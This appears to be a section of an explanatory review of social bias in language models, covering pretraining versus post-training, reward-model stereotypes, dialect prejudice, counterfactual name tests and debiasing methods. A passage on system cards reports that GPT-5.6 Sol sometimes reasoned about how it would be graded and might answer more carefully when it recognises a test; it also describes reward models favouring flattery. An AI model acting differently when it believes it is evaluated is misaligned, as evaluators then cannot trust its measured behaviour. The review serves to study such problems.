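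Other changes to the data had similarly mixed effects. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. A model trained on a mixture of two corpora had a higher StereoSet score than models trained on either corpus alone, although the difference from the more biased of those two models was within the margin of error.

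None of the 25 mixtures reached 50% on either test, but their developers had mostly chosen them to compare performance and had not designed them to reduce stereotypes. When Trhlik and colleagues added gender-swapped sentences to their data to reduce stereotypes, bias clearly fell.

### What post-training leaves in place

In the small OLMo 2 model, the overall score barely changed during post-training, but the score for race fell from 60% to 56% and the score for gender rose from 62% to 66%. These shifts amount to 19 and 11 sentence pairs, so they may not mean much.

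A stable score does not prove that the model still works in the same way inside. Yahia and colleagues therefore used activation patching, a method for locating the internal numbers, called activations, that produce a particular output. It needs three runs on each sentence:

1. In the clean run, the software records the activations and how strongly the model prefers the stereotyped sentence to its opposite.
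2. In the corrupted run, it adds random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. In the patched run, it keeps the noise but restores the clean activation at a single point in the network.

The effect of that point is the share of the lost preference that comes back:

effect = (restored − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

If the preference is 0.10 in the clean run, 0.02 in the corrupted run and 0.08 after patching, then patching restores 0.06 of the 0.08 that was lost, an effect of 75%. Yahia and colleagues measured this effect in the 1 to 1.5 billion parameter versions of OLMo 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The same points in the network mattered before and after post-training. They then inserted activations from the model before post-training into the finished assistant, and vice versa. This restored the preference about as well as the assistant's own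 activations did, so post-training seems to have left the underlying representation largely intact.

These results all concern the probability a model assigns to an isolated sentence. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice test with questions about people, but the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question. Because the stereotyped answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model that always answers "A" appears unbiased. The test therefore could not show whether stereotyped associations lead to stereotyped answers in these models.

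### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separates the two stages more directly. It covers 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One is the framing effect, where someone prefers a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Most do not involve social groups, although the set includes stereotyping and favouring one's own group.

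Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two collections of instructions and example answers, with three random seeds for each combination. Developers had previously used one collection to fine-tune OLMo-7B and the other to fine-tune T5-11B. Models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar biases if the instruction data caused them, while models with the same base should have similar biases if pretraining did.

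The models grouped more clearly by base model than by instruction data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect grouping and 0 means that the groups overlap, grouping by base model scored 0.10, by instruction data 0.03 and at random 0.01. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the instruction data, but 0.10 is still a weak grouping, and much of the variation had other causes.

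The base models also showed little of this bias before fine-tuning. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable. On one measure of it, T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50 after fine-tuning on its original instruction data, and OLMo went from 0.04 to −0.32. After the swap, most versions of each model still leaned in the same direction as before. It seems that fine-tuning brought out the biases and the base model determined their direction. It is unclear which feature of the base model did this, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text.

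### How preferences become scores

The instruction data in that experiment are used for supervised fine-tuning, which usually trains the model on example answers with the same objective as pretraining. If the examples always call the ward manager "he", the model will learn to do that too.

The next step uses preference data. Developers fit a reward model so that the difference between two scores predicts how often raters choose one answer over the other. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula, which is named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

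P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first answer leads by one point, the probability is 73%. If 66% of raters preferred the first answer, the best-fitting lead is ln(0.66 ÷ 0.34), or about 0.66 points. As with a merged safety label, it is impossible to tell from the score who objected.

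Finally, the developers adjust the assistant so that it gives answers with higher scores, while a penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ Z

Here β sets how much the scores count, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. (Some developers, including those of OLMo 2, adjust the model directly on preference data without training a separate reward model. This method is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO, and it relies on the same mathematics.)

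The formula shows that a gender-neutral reward model preserves the gender bias learned in pretraining, which helps explain why so much bias survives. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of calling a nurse "she" and a 30% chance of using "he". If the reward model gives both versions the same score, both probabilities change by the same factor and the split remains 70 to 30. With β set to 1, the "he" version would have to score 0.85 points higher to make the split even. If the "she" version scored one point higher instead, its share would rise to 86%.

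### Reward models have a history too

Reward models are rarely neutral, partly because developers build them from pretrained language models. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave every token in its vocabulary. In earlier work, a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom", although the same developer trained both on the same preference data.

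The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "friends". Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, before any preference training.

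They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and stopped changing about a third of the way through training. It became small with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, which is a realistic amount, since Anthropic's HH dataset is larger. But reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons, and a pair that other researchers had trained with a different method still had a large gap after more than 630,000.

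A preference for "freedom" over "love" matters because developers use reward models to correct language models. If both start from the same base model, the reward model may share the leaning it is supposed to correct. The preference harms nobody by itself, though, and one-word answers are very different from a conversation.

### Race and gender pull in different directions

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models on stereotypes directly. They presented a short context from StereoSet and checked whether the reward model gave a higher score to the stereotyped continuation or to its opposite. For Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, the results were:

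| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Anti-stereotype scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of pairs the anti-stereotype wins divided by the share the stereotype wins, so 0 means no overall preference. Skywork-8B would seem almost perfectly neutral from the total alone.

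Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied five leading reward models in depth. All five favoured stereotypes about gender, and four favoured those about professions. Four clearly leaned against stereotypes about race. All five leaned against those about religion, but only one of the religion results is statistically significant because there were so few pairs on that topic. In a larger group of 16 reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite, while on race seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred the opposite.

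Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. The base model may also matter. Reward models that ranked higher on a standard benchmark were more likely to avoid racial stereotypes, but this relationship disappeared among models from the same family. Most models trained with DPO showed a gender leaning near zero, so the leaning is typical of separate reward models, not of preference training in general.

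A model that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. InternLM2-7B, which had the strongest preference for anti-stereotypes of the five models, scored an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs, compared with 5% to 13% for the other four. Its apparent fairness also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2-7B behaved much more like the others and began to favour stereotypes slightly.

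Tests of the same bias can disagree too. ArmoRM-8B showed no preference between "he" and "she" in sentences about people at work, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet of the five reward models. The researchers did not train assistants with any of them, so the effect on actual conversations is unknown.

### Lists, jargon and flattery

Some biases seem to arise in preference training itself. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features that can make an answer look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then compared people's choices with those of several reward models and of commercial language models acting as judges.

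Across all five features, the models disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4% of the time. For jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They favored lists even more, but so did the raters, so there was little disagreement. The commercial models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, whereas people chose it about half the time.

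The training data explain part of this. When only one of two answers used jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This preference is slight, and jargon may have been more common in answers that were better for other reasons, but a reward model can still learn to use jargon as a shortcut for judging quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that, in their controlled pairs, the five features correlated slightly negatively with human preferences (−0.12) but clearly positively with the reward model's (+0.36).

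These features can lead to unfair treatment even though none of them refers to a social group. An assistant that has learned to use jargon is less useful to people without specialist training or with limited English. One that has learned to flatter may agree with a user who says men make better managers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by training the reward models on additional examples in which the exaggerated answer was rejected. The models' disagreement with people then fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and performance on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

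### Prejudice against a dialect

The best-known evidence that post-training can hide a bias without removing it comes from models that are now outdated. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted the matched guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to describe the speakers. They gave the models tweets in African American English and versions of them in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". They then measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, "intelligent" or "lazy", using prompts that never mentioned race.

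Hofmann and colleagues compared the results with surveys of Americans' stereotypes about African Americans that go back to 1933. The models linked the dialect to adjectives more negative than those in any of the surveys. When the researchers asked the models about African Americans explicitly, the adjectives were much more positive.

The dialect also affected hypothetical decisions. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases if the text was in African American English and in 62.1% if it was in standard English. For a defendant guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Courts don't decide cases this way, but companies do use language models to screen job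 applicants.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained without it, with GPT-3.5. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it did not change significantly (−1.15 in GPT-3 and −1.03 in GPT-3.5). The two models may differ in other ways, but the result is what the formula for post-training would predict. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets had no examples that would teach a model to treat African American English and Standard American English equally.

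Later studies confirm some of these findings and complicate others. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used the same technique and found that all the models it tested had negative associations even when the prompt named African Americans, so overt bias has not disappeared from every model. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of tweets on a scale, either one at a time or in pairs, and found more dialect bias when the writers were rated in pairs. A recruiter who asks an assistant to compare two applicants might therefore get a more biased answer than one who asks about each separately.

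Scarce data probably contribute to dialect bias. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Reward models may then add to the bias. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models agreed with human preferences less often on texts in African American English, by 4% on average. They also often gave these texts lower scores, and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the user had written in the dialect.

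Elle traced the problem through the whole process using pairs of texts with the same meaning in both dialects. Tokenisers, which split text into pieces called tokens, used slightly more tokens per word for African American English. They might keep "building" whole but cut "buildin'" into three tokens. This was a minor cause. When Elle made nine models read every text letter by letter, the accuracy gap between the dialects grew in five and shrank in four.

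The larger difference came from what the models had learned. Across nine pretrained models, loss averaged 0.56 higher on African American English than on standard English, so the models typically gave the correct next token about 57% of the probability they gave it in standard English. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell by 3.1 percentage points when the question was in African American English, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The gap appeared in every model family Elle tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

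Elle's results for reward models are less clear-cut than those of Mire and colleagues. Most of the ten reward models scored the same answer differently depending on the dialect of the question, but the effects were small. Scores were higher for standard English in programming problems and for African American English in planning problems. Elle did not train any models, so the study can show differences at each stage but not which stage caused them.

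### Is pretraining the only place to fix bias?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining, but their experiments support only the narrower claim that the post-training they examined did not remove the bias. They did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes, and the formula for preference training implies that a model will keep any tendency that does not affect the scores.

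Post-training has often changed the biases that developers targeted. GPT-3.5 described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did. Adding the right examples reduced reward models' bias toward flattery and jargon, and 100,000 comparisons were enough to narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma. These improvements were partial and limited to biases that someone had thought of. GPT-3.5 was no less biased than GPT-3 against speakers of African American English, despite its more favourable descriptions of African Americans.

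Bias is also hard to reduce during pretraining. The same filter can raise a stereotype score in one corpus and lower it in another, and every test on a large model is expensive. Many companies build their assistants on another developer's base model and cannot change its pretraining. They can still choose between base models, and Christian and colleagues argue that this choice involves values as well as performance.

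It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to the assistants most people use. Yahia and colleagues tested only models of up to 13 billion parameters, and most of the studies measured probabilities or scores for short, isolated texts. Commercial assistants are usually much larger and run with standing instructions and guardrails that such tests bypass. A model could keep a stereotyped association but almost never express it in an answer. It could also give worse advice to users who write in dialect, even if it passes every test that mentions a group by name.

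For now, it makes sense for developers to address bias in both pretraining and post-training. A team that trains its own base model can first test data changes on small models, as Trhlik and colleagues did. A team that starts from someone else's model can add preference pairs in which the same question appears in two dialects and the better answer is marked as preferred both times.

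## How bias is measured and corrected in a dialogue system

Users see a dialogue system's answers, not its internal scores, so researchers also test a finished system by comparing its answers. The main method, counterfactual testing, is to send the system two messages that differ only in a cue to group identity.

### Testing with counterfactual pairs

The test has four steps:

1. Build the pair. The tester writes one request and changes only the cue, for example by signing the nurse's question about pay "Maria" in one version and "Mark" in the other.
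2. Sample answers. An assistant picks its words partly at random, so the tester collects several answers to each version, each in a new conversation.
3. Score the answers. The score can be a figure in the answer, such as the salary, or the verdict of a classifier, a person or another language model.
4. Compare the averages:

gap = average score for version A − average score for version B

Suppose the assistant suggests £44,000, £45,000, £46,000, £47,000 and £48,000 to Maria in five attempts, and £46,000, £47,000, £48,000, £49,000 and £50,000 to Mark. The averages are £46,000 and £48,000, so the gap is −£2,000. A tester who asked only once for each name could have got £48,000 for Maria and £46,000 for Mark, and concluded that the assistant favours women.

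Even a consistent difference between the system's responses for Maria and Mark would not prove gender bias, because "Maria" may also suggest an ethnic background or an age. Careful testers therefore use many names for each group and many different requests.

### Gender and dialect in 2019

In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) ran an early large test of this kind. They trained two chatbots on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges: a generative one that wrote its replies word by word, and a retrieval one that picked them from 500,000 existing messages. They then used software to swap listed words in messages from another Twitter collection, replacing "he" with "she" and "dad" with "mom" to test for gender bias, and "this" with "dis" and "very good" with "supafly" to test for dialect bias. Each comparison used 300,000 pairs of original and altered messages.

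| Chatbot | Words in the message | Offensive replies | Strongly negative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Male | 36.8% | 0.71% |
| Generative | Female | 40.1% | 1.15% |
| Generative | Standard English | 26.1% | 0.39% |
| Generative | African American English | 27.1% | 0.47% |
| Retrieval | Male | 21.1% | 1.86% |
| Retrieval | Female | 23.8% | 1.96% |
| Retrieval | Standard English | 12.4% | 1.38% |
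| Retrieval | African American English | 16.4% | 1.54% |

Both chatbots did worse on the female and African American English versions. When a message praised someone's cute laugh, the retrieval chatbot replied to the "he" version that he was the sweetest, and to the "she" version that she was cute but "also kinda evil". The generative chatbot used 63% more family words in its replies to the female versions, but the difference in career words was small enough to be due to chance.

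For a percentage, the uncertainty of a gap depends on the two rates and the number of pairs:

standard error = √[(p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

With rates of 36.8% and 40.1% and 300,000 pairs, the standard error of the gap is about 0.13 percentage points. The gap is 3.3 points, more than 25 times as large, so chance cannot explain it. With this many pairs, though, even a gap of a third of a point would be statistically significant, whether or not it mattered to anyone.

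Liu and colleagues concluded that the chatbots are ruder to women. Their test does not quite support this, because the swapped words mostly describe the people a message mentions rather than its writer. A man who writes about his wife would get the "female" replies. In the dialect test, a standard sentence with "dis" and "supafly" inserted is closer to a caricature of African American English than to the dialect itself, which has its own grammar. The chatbots may have reacted to slang in general. Hofmann and colleagues later avoided this problem by starting from real tweets in the dialect.

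### User names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (OpenAI, 2024) used the method to study how ChatGPT treats its users. It defines first-person fairness as fairness towards the user. Most earlier research had looked at institutions that use software to judge someone else, such as a job applicant. The researchers used names as the cue because ChatGPT can remember a user's name and people often reveal it, for instance when they ask for help with an email.

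The study covered names associated with two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, six language models, and 66 tasks in nine domains. The researchers analysed millions of real requests. To protect privacy, they had GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, compare the answers and report only general patterns. GPT-4o did not know which answer had gone to which name. It judged whether the difference would reflect a harmful stereotype if, say, the first answer had gone to a woman and the second to a man, and then judged the reverse assignment. The measure of bias subtracts one rate from the other:

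net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit a stereotype − share that fit it in reverse

Subtracting the reverse-stereotype rate from the stereotype rate removes differences that arise by chance. An assistant that chose between stories about nurses and engineers at random would sometimes give Amanda the nurse story and John the engineer story, but it would do the opposite equally often. If 50 of 10,000 pairs fit a stereotype and 40 fit its reverse, the net rate is 0.5% − 0.4% = 0.1%.

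OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found that names led to harmful stereotypes in around 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. The quality of the answers, including their accuracy, did not differ between groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most biased model, and the request "Write a story" produced stereotypes most often. Users with female-sounding names got more stories with female heroes, which some of them may prefer.

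Post-training, including reinforcement learning, significantly reduced the harmful stereotypes. This result is compatible with Yahia and colleagues' findings if post-training teaches a model not to express the stereotyped associations it still has.

A rate of 0.1% is still 1,000 answers in every million. The figure for race is also less certain than the one for gender, because GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time for gender stereotypes but less often for racial ones. It identified fewer racial stereotypes and may have missed some. The study mainly covered English and common American names. A name is also a fairly weak cue. A user's dialect reveals more about their background in every message, and tests of dialect have found much larger effects.

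### The name test in system cards

OpenAI made the name test part of its standard evaluations and reports the results in its system cards, which describe the testing and safety of new models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a harder version with more than 600 prompts. In each conversation, the user gives a name, such as Brian or Ashley, and then makes a request, such as for a fairytale. GPT-4o rates the differences in the responses.

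The test uses prompts that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. OpenAI estimates that these prompts are about ten times as difficult as ordinary requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate bias in normal use. A model with a gap of 5% on the test would get a published score of 0.5%. By this measure, GPT-5.4 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, or slightly better.

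Dividing by ten is probably not right for every model. Prompts that revealed bias in GPT-4o-mini may reveal little in a newer model, which could show bias on different prompts. Keeping GPT-4o as the judge makes it easier to compare models over time, but every comparison will omit any bias that GPT-4o fails to detect. The test also compares only male and female names, so a model could become more biased about race without its score changing.

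OpenAI kept the name test for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, but published the GPT-5.6 results as a chart without discussing them. The GPT-5.6 card also reports that the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded, and did so more than GPT-5.5. This was very rare when OpenAI simulated ordinary use but significantly more common in some artificial tests. OpenAI did not link this behaviour to the name test, but it could affect the results. Hundreds of conversations that open with a name and then ask for a fairytale look little like real use, and a model that recognises a test may answer more carefully than usual. Tests that use real requests, as the 2024 study did, are less likely to have this problem.

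### Political even-handedness

The worry about political bias is mainly about which views an answer favours, so names are unsuitable for testing it. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test for political bias in a report that Fox News identifies as *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs*. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, the test contains roughly 500 prompts on about 100 topics, each framed from five ideological perspectives. For instance, a neutral question about immigration might also have versions from an angry supporter of open borders and an angry opponent.

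A language model scores each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- escalating the user's charged language
- stating a political opinion as the assistant's own
- covering one side better than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that the "instant" and "thinking" versions of GPT-5 both had 30% less bias than earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of real-world answers showed signs of political bias.

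The 30% is a relative figure, which is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. A fall from 0.50 to 0.35 and a fall from 0.010 to 0.007 are both 30% reductions, but only the first would make much difference to users. Averaging the five faults could also hide a change in the kind of bias, for example if an assistant stopped volunteering opinions but started refusing more questions.

A more basic objection is that OpenAI set the standard, ran the test and graded its own product. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* explains that the company derived the criteria from its Model Spec, the rulebook for how its models should behave, and that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. The test therefore measures how well the model follows OpenAI's idea of objectivity, which is useful to know, but someone with a different idea could reasonably reject the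 result. Researchers have called for independent replication, which would at least show whether other graders reach the same scores.

Testers can use counterfactual pairs of requests that differ only in the position to be argued. For example, a tester might request a persuasive essay for stricter voter identification laws and another against them, then compare their length, quality of evidence and number of warnings. This avoids having to define a perfectly neutral essay. But equal treatment is only a sensible standard where reasonable people disagree about values or uncertain evidence. An assistant should not make an essay claiming that vaccines cause autism as convincing as one claiming that they don't. Someone still has to decide which disputes deserve equal treatment, and political opponents often disagree about that.

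### What averages and stereotype benchmarks miss

Large biases in opposite directions can cancel out, so a system can have an average gap of zero without treating everyone alike. Suppose an assistant suggests a salary £3,000 lower to women than to men when they ask about engineering jobs, and £3,000 higher when they ask about nursing. If it gets equal numbers of questions about each, the average gap is zero, but every user gets advice that depends on gender.

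Skywork-8B's stereotype score was near zero because its preference for gender stereotypes offset its preference against racial ones. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found the same kind of cancellation within gender alone. They used WinoGender, a set of sentences about people at work in which only the pronoun changes. Across 60 occupations, the reward model Eurus-RM-7B scored the "she" version an average of 1.2 points lower than the "he" version. The average difference was 27 points when its direction was ignored, because the model strongly preferred "she" in some occupations and "he" in others.

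Developers can avoid this mistake by publishing results for each group and topic, together with the average size of the gaps regardless of direction. This average needs a baseline, because random variation also produces gaps. A tester can get one by sending the same message twice and measuring how much the answers differ.

Like ArmoRM-8B, some other reward models have conflicting results on gender. Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 16 reward models on WinoGender and StereoSet. Six had no significant preference between male and female versions on WinoGender, but three of those six significantly preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet. Overall, a model's result on one test poorly predicted its result on the other. The tests measure different things, since a model can score "he" and "she" equally and still score a sentence about a woman who cooks higher than one about a woman who repairs cars.

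Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect results as much as differences between models. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, between 9% and 32% of the reward models' choices on WinoGender changed, and Skywork-8B's preference for male versions fell by more than half. In a related test of everyday moral judgement, one model's accuracy rose from 39% to almost 100% when the researchers phrased the task differently. Scores from a stereotype benchmark that uses a single prompt format may therefore reflect the format as well as the model's bias.

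InternLM2-7B's preference for irrelevant text was part of a wider pattern. Among the 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more strongly tended to have a weaker preference for sentences that fitted the context. A developer who chose a model by its stereotype score alone might get one that scores irrelevant answers above relevant ones.

Other gaps are harder to fill by improving the same test. The benchmarks in this study are in English, reflect the social norms of their sources and do not fully cover people who belong to several groups, such as older Black women. They also score prepared sentences, so they cannot detect the unequal follow-up questions that Laban and colleagues describe. Stereotype benchmarks are still useful for finding problems with little effort during development, but a good score is weak evidence that the finished assistant treats its users fairly.

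### Correcting the data: the LIGHT study

Once a test has found a bias, developers can correct the data, the training or the running system. In *Queens are Powerful too*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2019) mainly corrected the data, which came from LIGHT, the fantasy game with dialogues written by crowdworkers. Each worker received a character and a short description of it, called a "persona", and played that character in a written conversation with another worker.

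LIGHT had 258 male characters, 159 female characters and 1,460 with no stated gender. Its personas mentioned men almost three times as often as women. In its dialogues, 73% of the gendered words were male, the highest share in the six collections Dinan and colleagues compared. In ConvAI2, a collection of small talk between strangers, the share was 50%.

The descriptions were also unequal. One wife was "loyal and loving", but her husband seemed to stay with her only out of duty. Another woman was described only as "farmer Bob's wife". Three annotators checked each persona for offensive content, and just over 2% of the personas were flagged by at least one of them. Nobody flagged these two, so a filter for offensive language would not have helped.

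The chatbot trained on this collection was more biased than the collection itself. Dinan and colleagues examined the chatbot's replies at points in conversations where the human writer's reply had contained female words and no male ones. Nearly 78% of the gendered words in the chatbot's replies were male. In one conversation, a character introduced herself as Abigail, and the chatbot answered, "my name is abigail. i am the king of this kingdom."

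LIGHT may not be the only cause of this bias. The researchers had first trained the model on 2.2 billion Reddit comments, and about 70% of the gendered words in the Reddit collection they examined were male. They also used beam search, which tends to exaggerate whatever is common.

They tried three corrections:

- Word swapping. Software copied every dialogue that contained a gendered word and replaced the word with its counterpart, so that a grandmother became a grandfather. This is cheap, but it can produce ungrammatical sentences and only works for words on the list.
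- New characters and dialogues. Workers rewrote existing personas for the opposite gender and invented new ones. Although the instructions asked for diverse characters and gave an adventurous woman as an example, the workers created three times as many men as women. Dinan and colleagues discarded the new men. They added 2,629 personas and 507 dialogues in total, and the dialogues increased the size of the collection by about 6%.
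- Controlled generation. Software sorted the human replies into four groups according to whether they contained male words, female words, both or neither. It added a marker for the group to the model's input during training. The model learned what each marker meant, so a developer could later choose a marker to control how gendered its replies were.

Each correction helped, and a model that combined all three did best. The new dialogues alone were less effective, so adding better data was not enough. An automatic classifier labeled 10.4% of the combined model's replies as offensive, compared with 14.3% of the original chatbot's and 13.0% of the human writers'.

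Human evaluators also compared conversations with the original chatbot and the combined one, which the researchers had set to use no gendered words. The evaluators found the combined chatbot's gender harder to guess but found the chatbot just as engaging, which is good evidence that a correction does not have to make a chatbot less engaging.

The automatic results somewhat overstate how well the controlled models would perform in real use. For each test conversation, Dinan and colleagues gave the model the marker that matched the human writer's actual reply. In real use no such reply exists, so a developer has to choose the setting. The neutral setting removes women from the conversation along with men, so it does little to correct the shortage of women in the game.

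Liu and colleagues object that counting gendered words confuses bias with reasonable differences between genders. A queen character who says she spends her days doing embroidery might improve the word count while repeating a stereotype. Dinan and colleagues acknowledge that their word lists lack terms such as "hag" and "wench", which are common in LIGHT. Their results are strong evidence that developers can control how often a chatbot mentions men and women, but much weaker evidence about how it portrays them.

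### Correcting the training: Debiased-Chat

Liu and colleagues had also tried to correct their generative chatbot. Besides swapping words in the training data, they added a penalty to the training objective for differences between the embeddings of paired words:

new loss = ordinary loss + k × (sum of the distances between paired words)

The constant k sets the strength of the penalty. Training pushes the numbers that represent "he" and "she" closer together until the model can barely distinguish them. The chatbot then gave almost the same reply to both versions of a message, which eliminated the measured gender gap.

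Identical replies are sometimes wrong. A chatbot that cannot tell "he" from "she" may say that a man gave birth. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias for Neural Dialogue Generation with Adversarial Learning*, tried to remove bias while keeping legitimate references to gender. Their method, Debiased-Chat, works as follows:

1. The researchers collected sentences that mentioned one gender and removed any that were offensive, strongly emotional or about careers or family. They treated the rest as unbiased.
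2. On these sentences, they trained a network to split each sentence into two lists of numbers. One was meant to hold legitimate information about gender, such as the word "actress", and the other everything else.
3. They applied this network to the chatbot's replies and trained two classifiers to guess from each list whether the conversation was about a man or a woman.
4. They trained the chatbot so that the first classifier would succeed and the second would fail, while also training it to imitate human replies.

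The fourth step makes the training adversarial. If the chatbot keeps calling women jealous, the second classifier can learn to use "jealous" as a clue, and the chatbot then has to stop using the word that way. The researchers alternated between improving the second classifier and the chatbot until the chatbot passed a fairness test.

They compared Debiased-Chat with the two simpler corrections on chatbots trained on Twitter and on Reddit discussions of films. The share of offensive replies was:

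| Training | Twitter, male | Twitter, female | Reddit, male | Reddit, female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 22.3% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Word swapping | 30.8% | 32.1% | 38.3% | 52.9% |
| Embedding penalty | 24.1% | 24.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Debiased-Chat | 12.8% | 13.3% | 17.4% | 17.8% |

The embedding penalty closed the gap on Reddit, but almost half of the chatbot's replies to each version became offensive. A developer who looked only at the gap would have considered this a perfect correction. On Reddit, word swapping more than doubled the gap and also widened the differences in career and family words. Such swings are probably larger in chatbots like these because they give the same few replies to many messages, so a single offensive stock phrase can change the rate of offensive replies a lot.

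Debiased-Chat gave the fewest offensive replies, left gaps of only about half a percentage point, and used more varied wording than the original chatbot. But part of the improvement came from giving fewer strongly positive replies to both genders. On Twitter, the original chatbot gave such replies to 12.2% of the male versions and 4.6% of the female ones, while Debiased-Chat gave them to 3.3% and 2.9%. Women did not gain on this measure, and the small remaining gap was still statistically significant.

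The sample replies also give reason to question the idea of "legitimate" gender information. Debiased-Chat responded to a message about a sick boy by saying that he was a very handsome man. When the message was about a sick girl, it twice called her a beautiful woman. The researchers present this as a success because "handsome" and "beautiful" are the gendered words they wanted to keep. Yet both replies ignore the illness, and commenting on a sick girl's looks is not free of bias. The first step of the method had removed only the kinds of bias that the researchers had listed in advance, which did not include remarks about appearance.

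The final fairness test used the same measures as the test used to decide when to stop training, so a good result was likely. The researchers did not ask people to rate the replies. Debiased-Chat shows that a system can reduce a measured gap without giving identical answers, but not how well the method would work on a bias that nobody had defined beforehand.

### Correcting the running system

Developers can also change a system's behaviour without retraining it. The simplest way is to add an instruction to the text that the model receives before each conversation, such as "Do not infer the user's gender or background from their name." Such an instruction takes minutes to change. OpenAI similarly used this text in GPT-5.4 Thinking for its rules about when the system must ask the user for confirmation, and gives speed as one reason.

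Instructions can have large effects, as when Zhang and colleagues asked a model for answers that represented diverse values. But because models are sensitive to wording, a later instruction may undo what an earlier one achieved. A model could also follow an instruction to ignore gender too literally. Most women before menopause need more iron than men do, so an assistant that gives everyone the same advice about iron will be wrong for some users. The best response is to ask the user or give both figures, rather than guess from the user's name.

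A developer could instead hide the user's name from the model. This would prevent bias based on a stored name, but the assistant could no longer sign an email for the user. The model's responses could still be biased by the name in a pasted CV or by the user's dialect.

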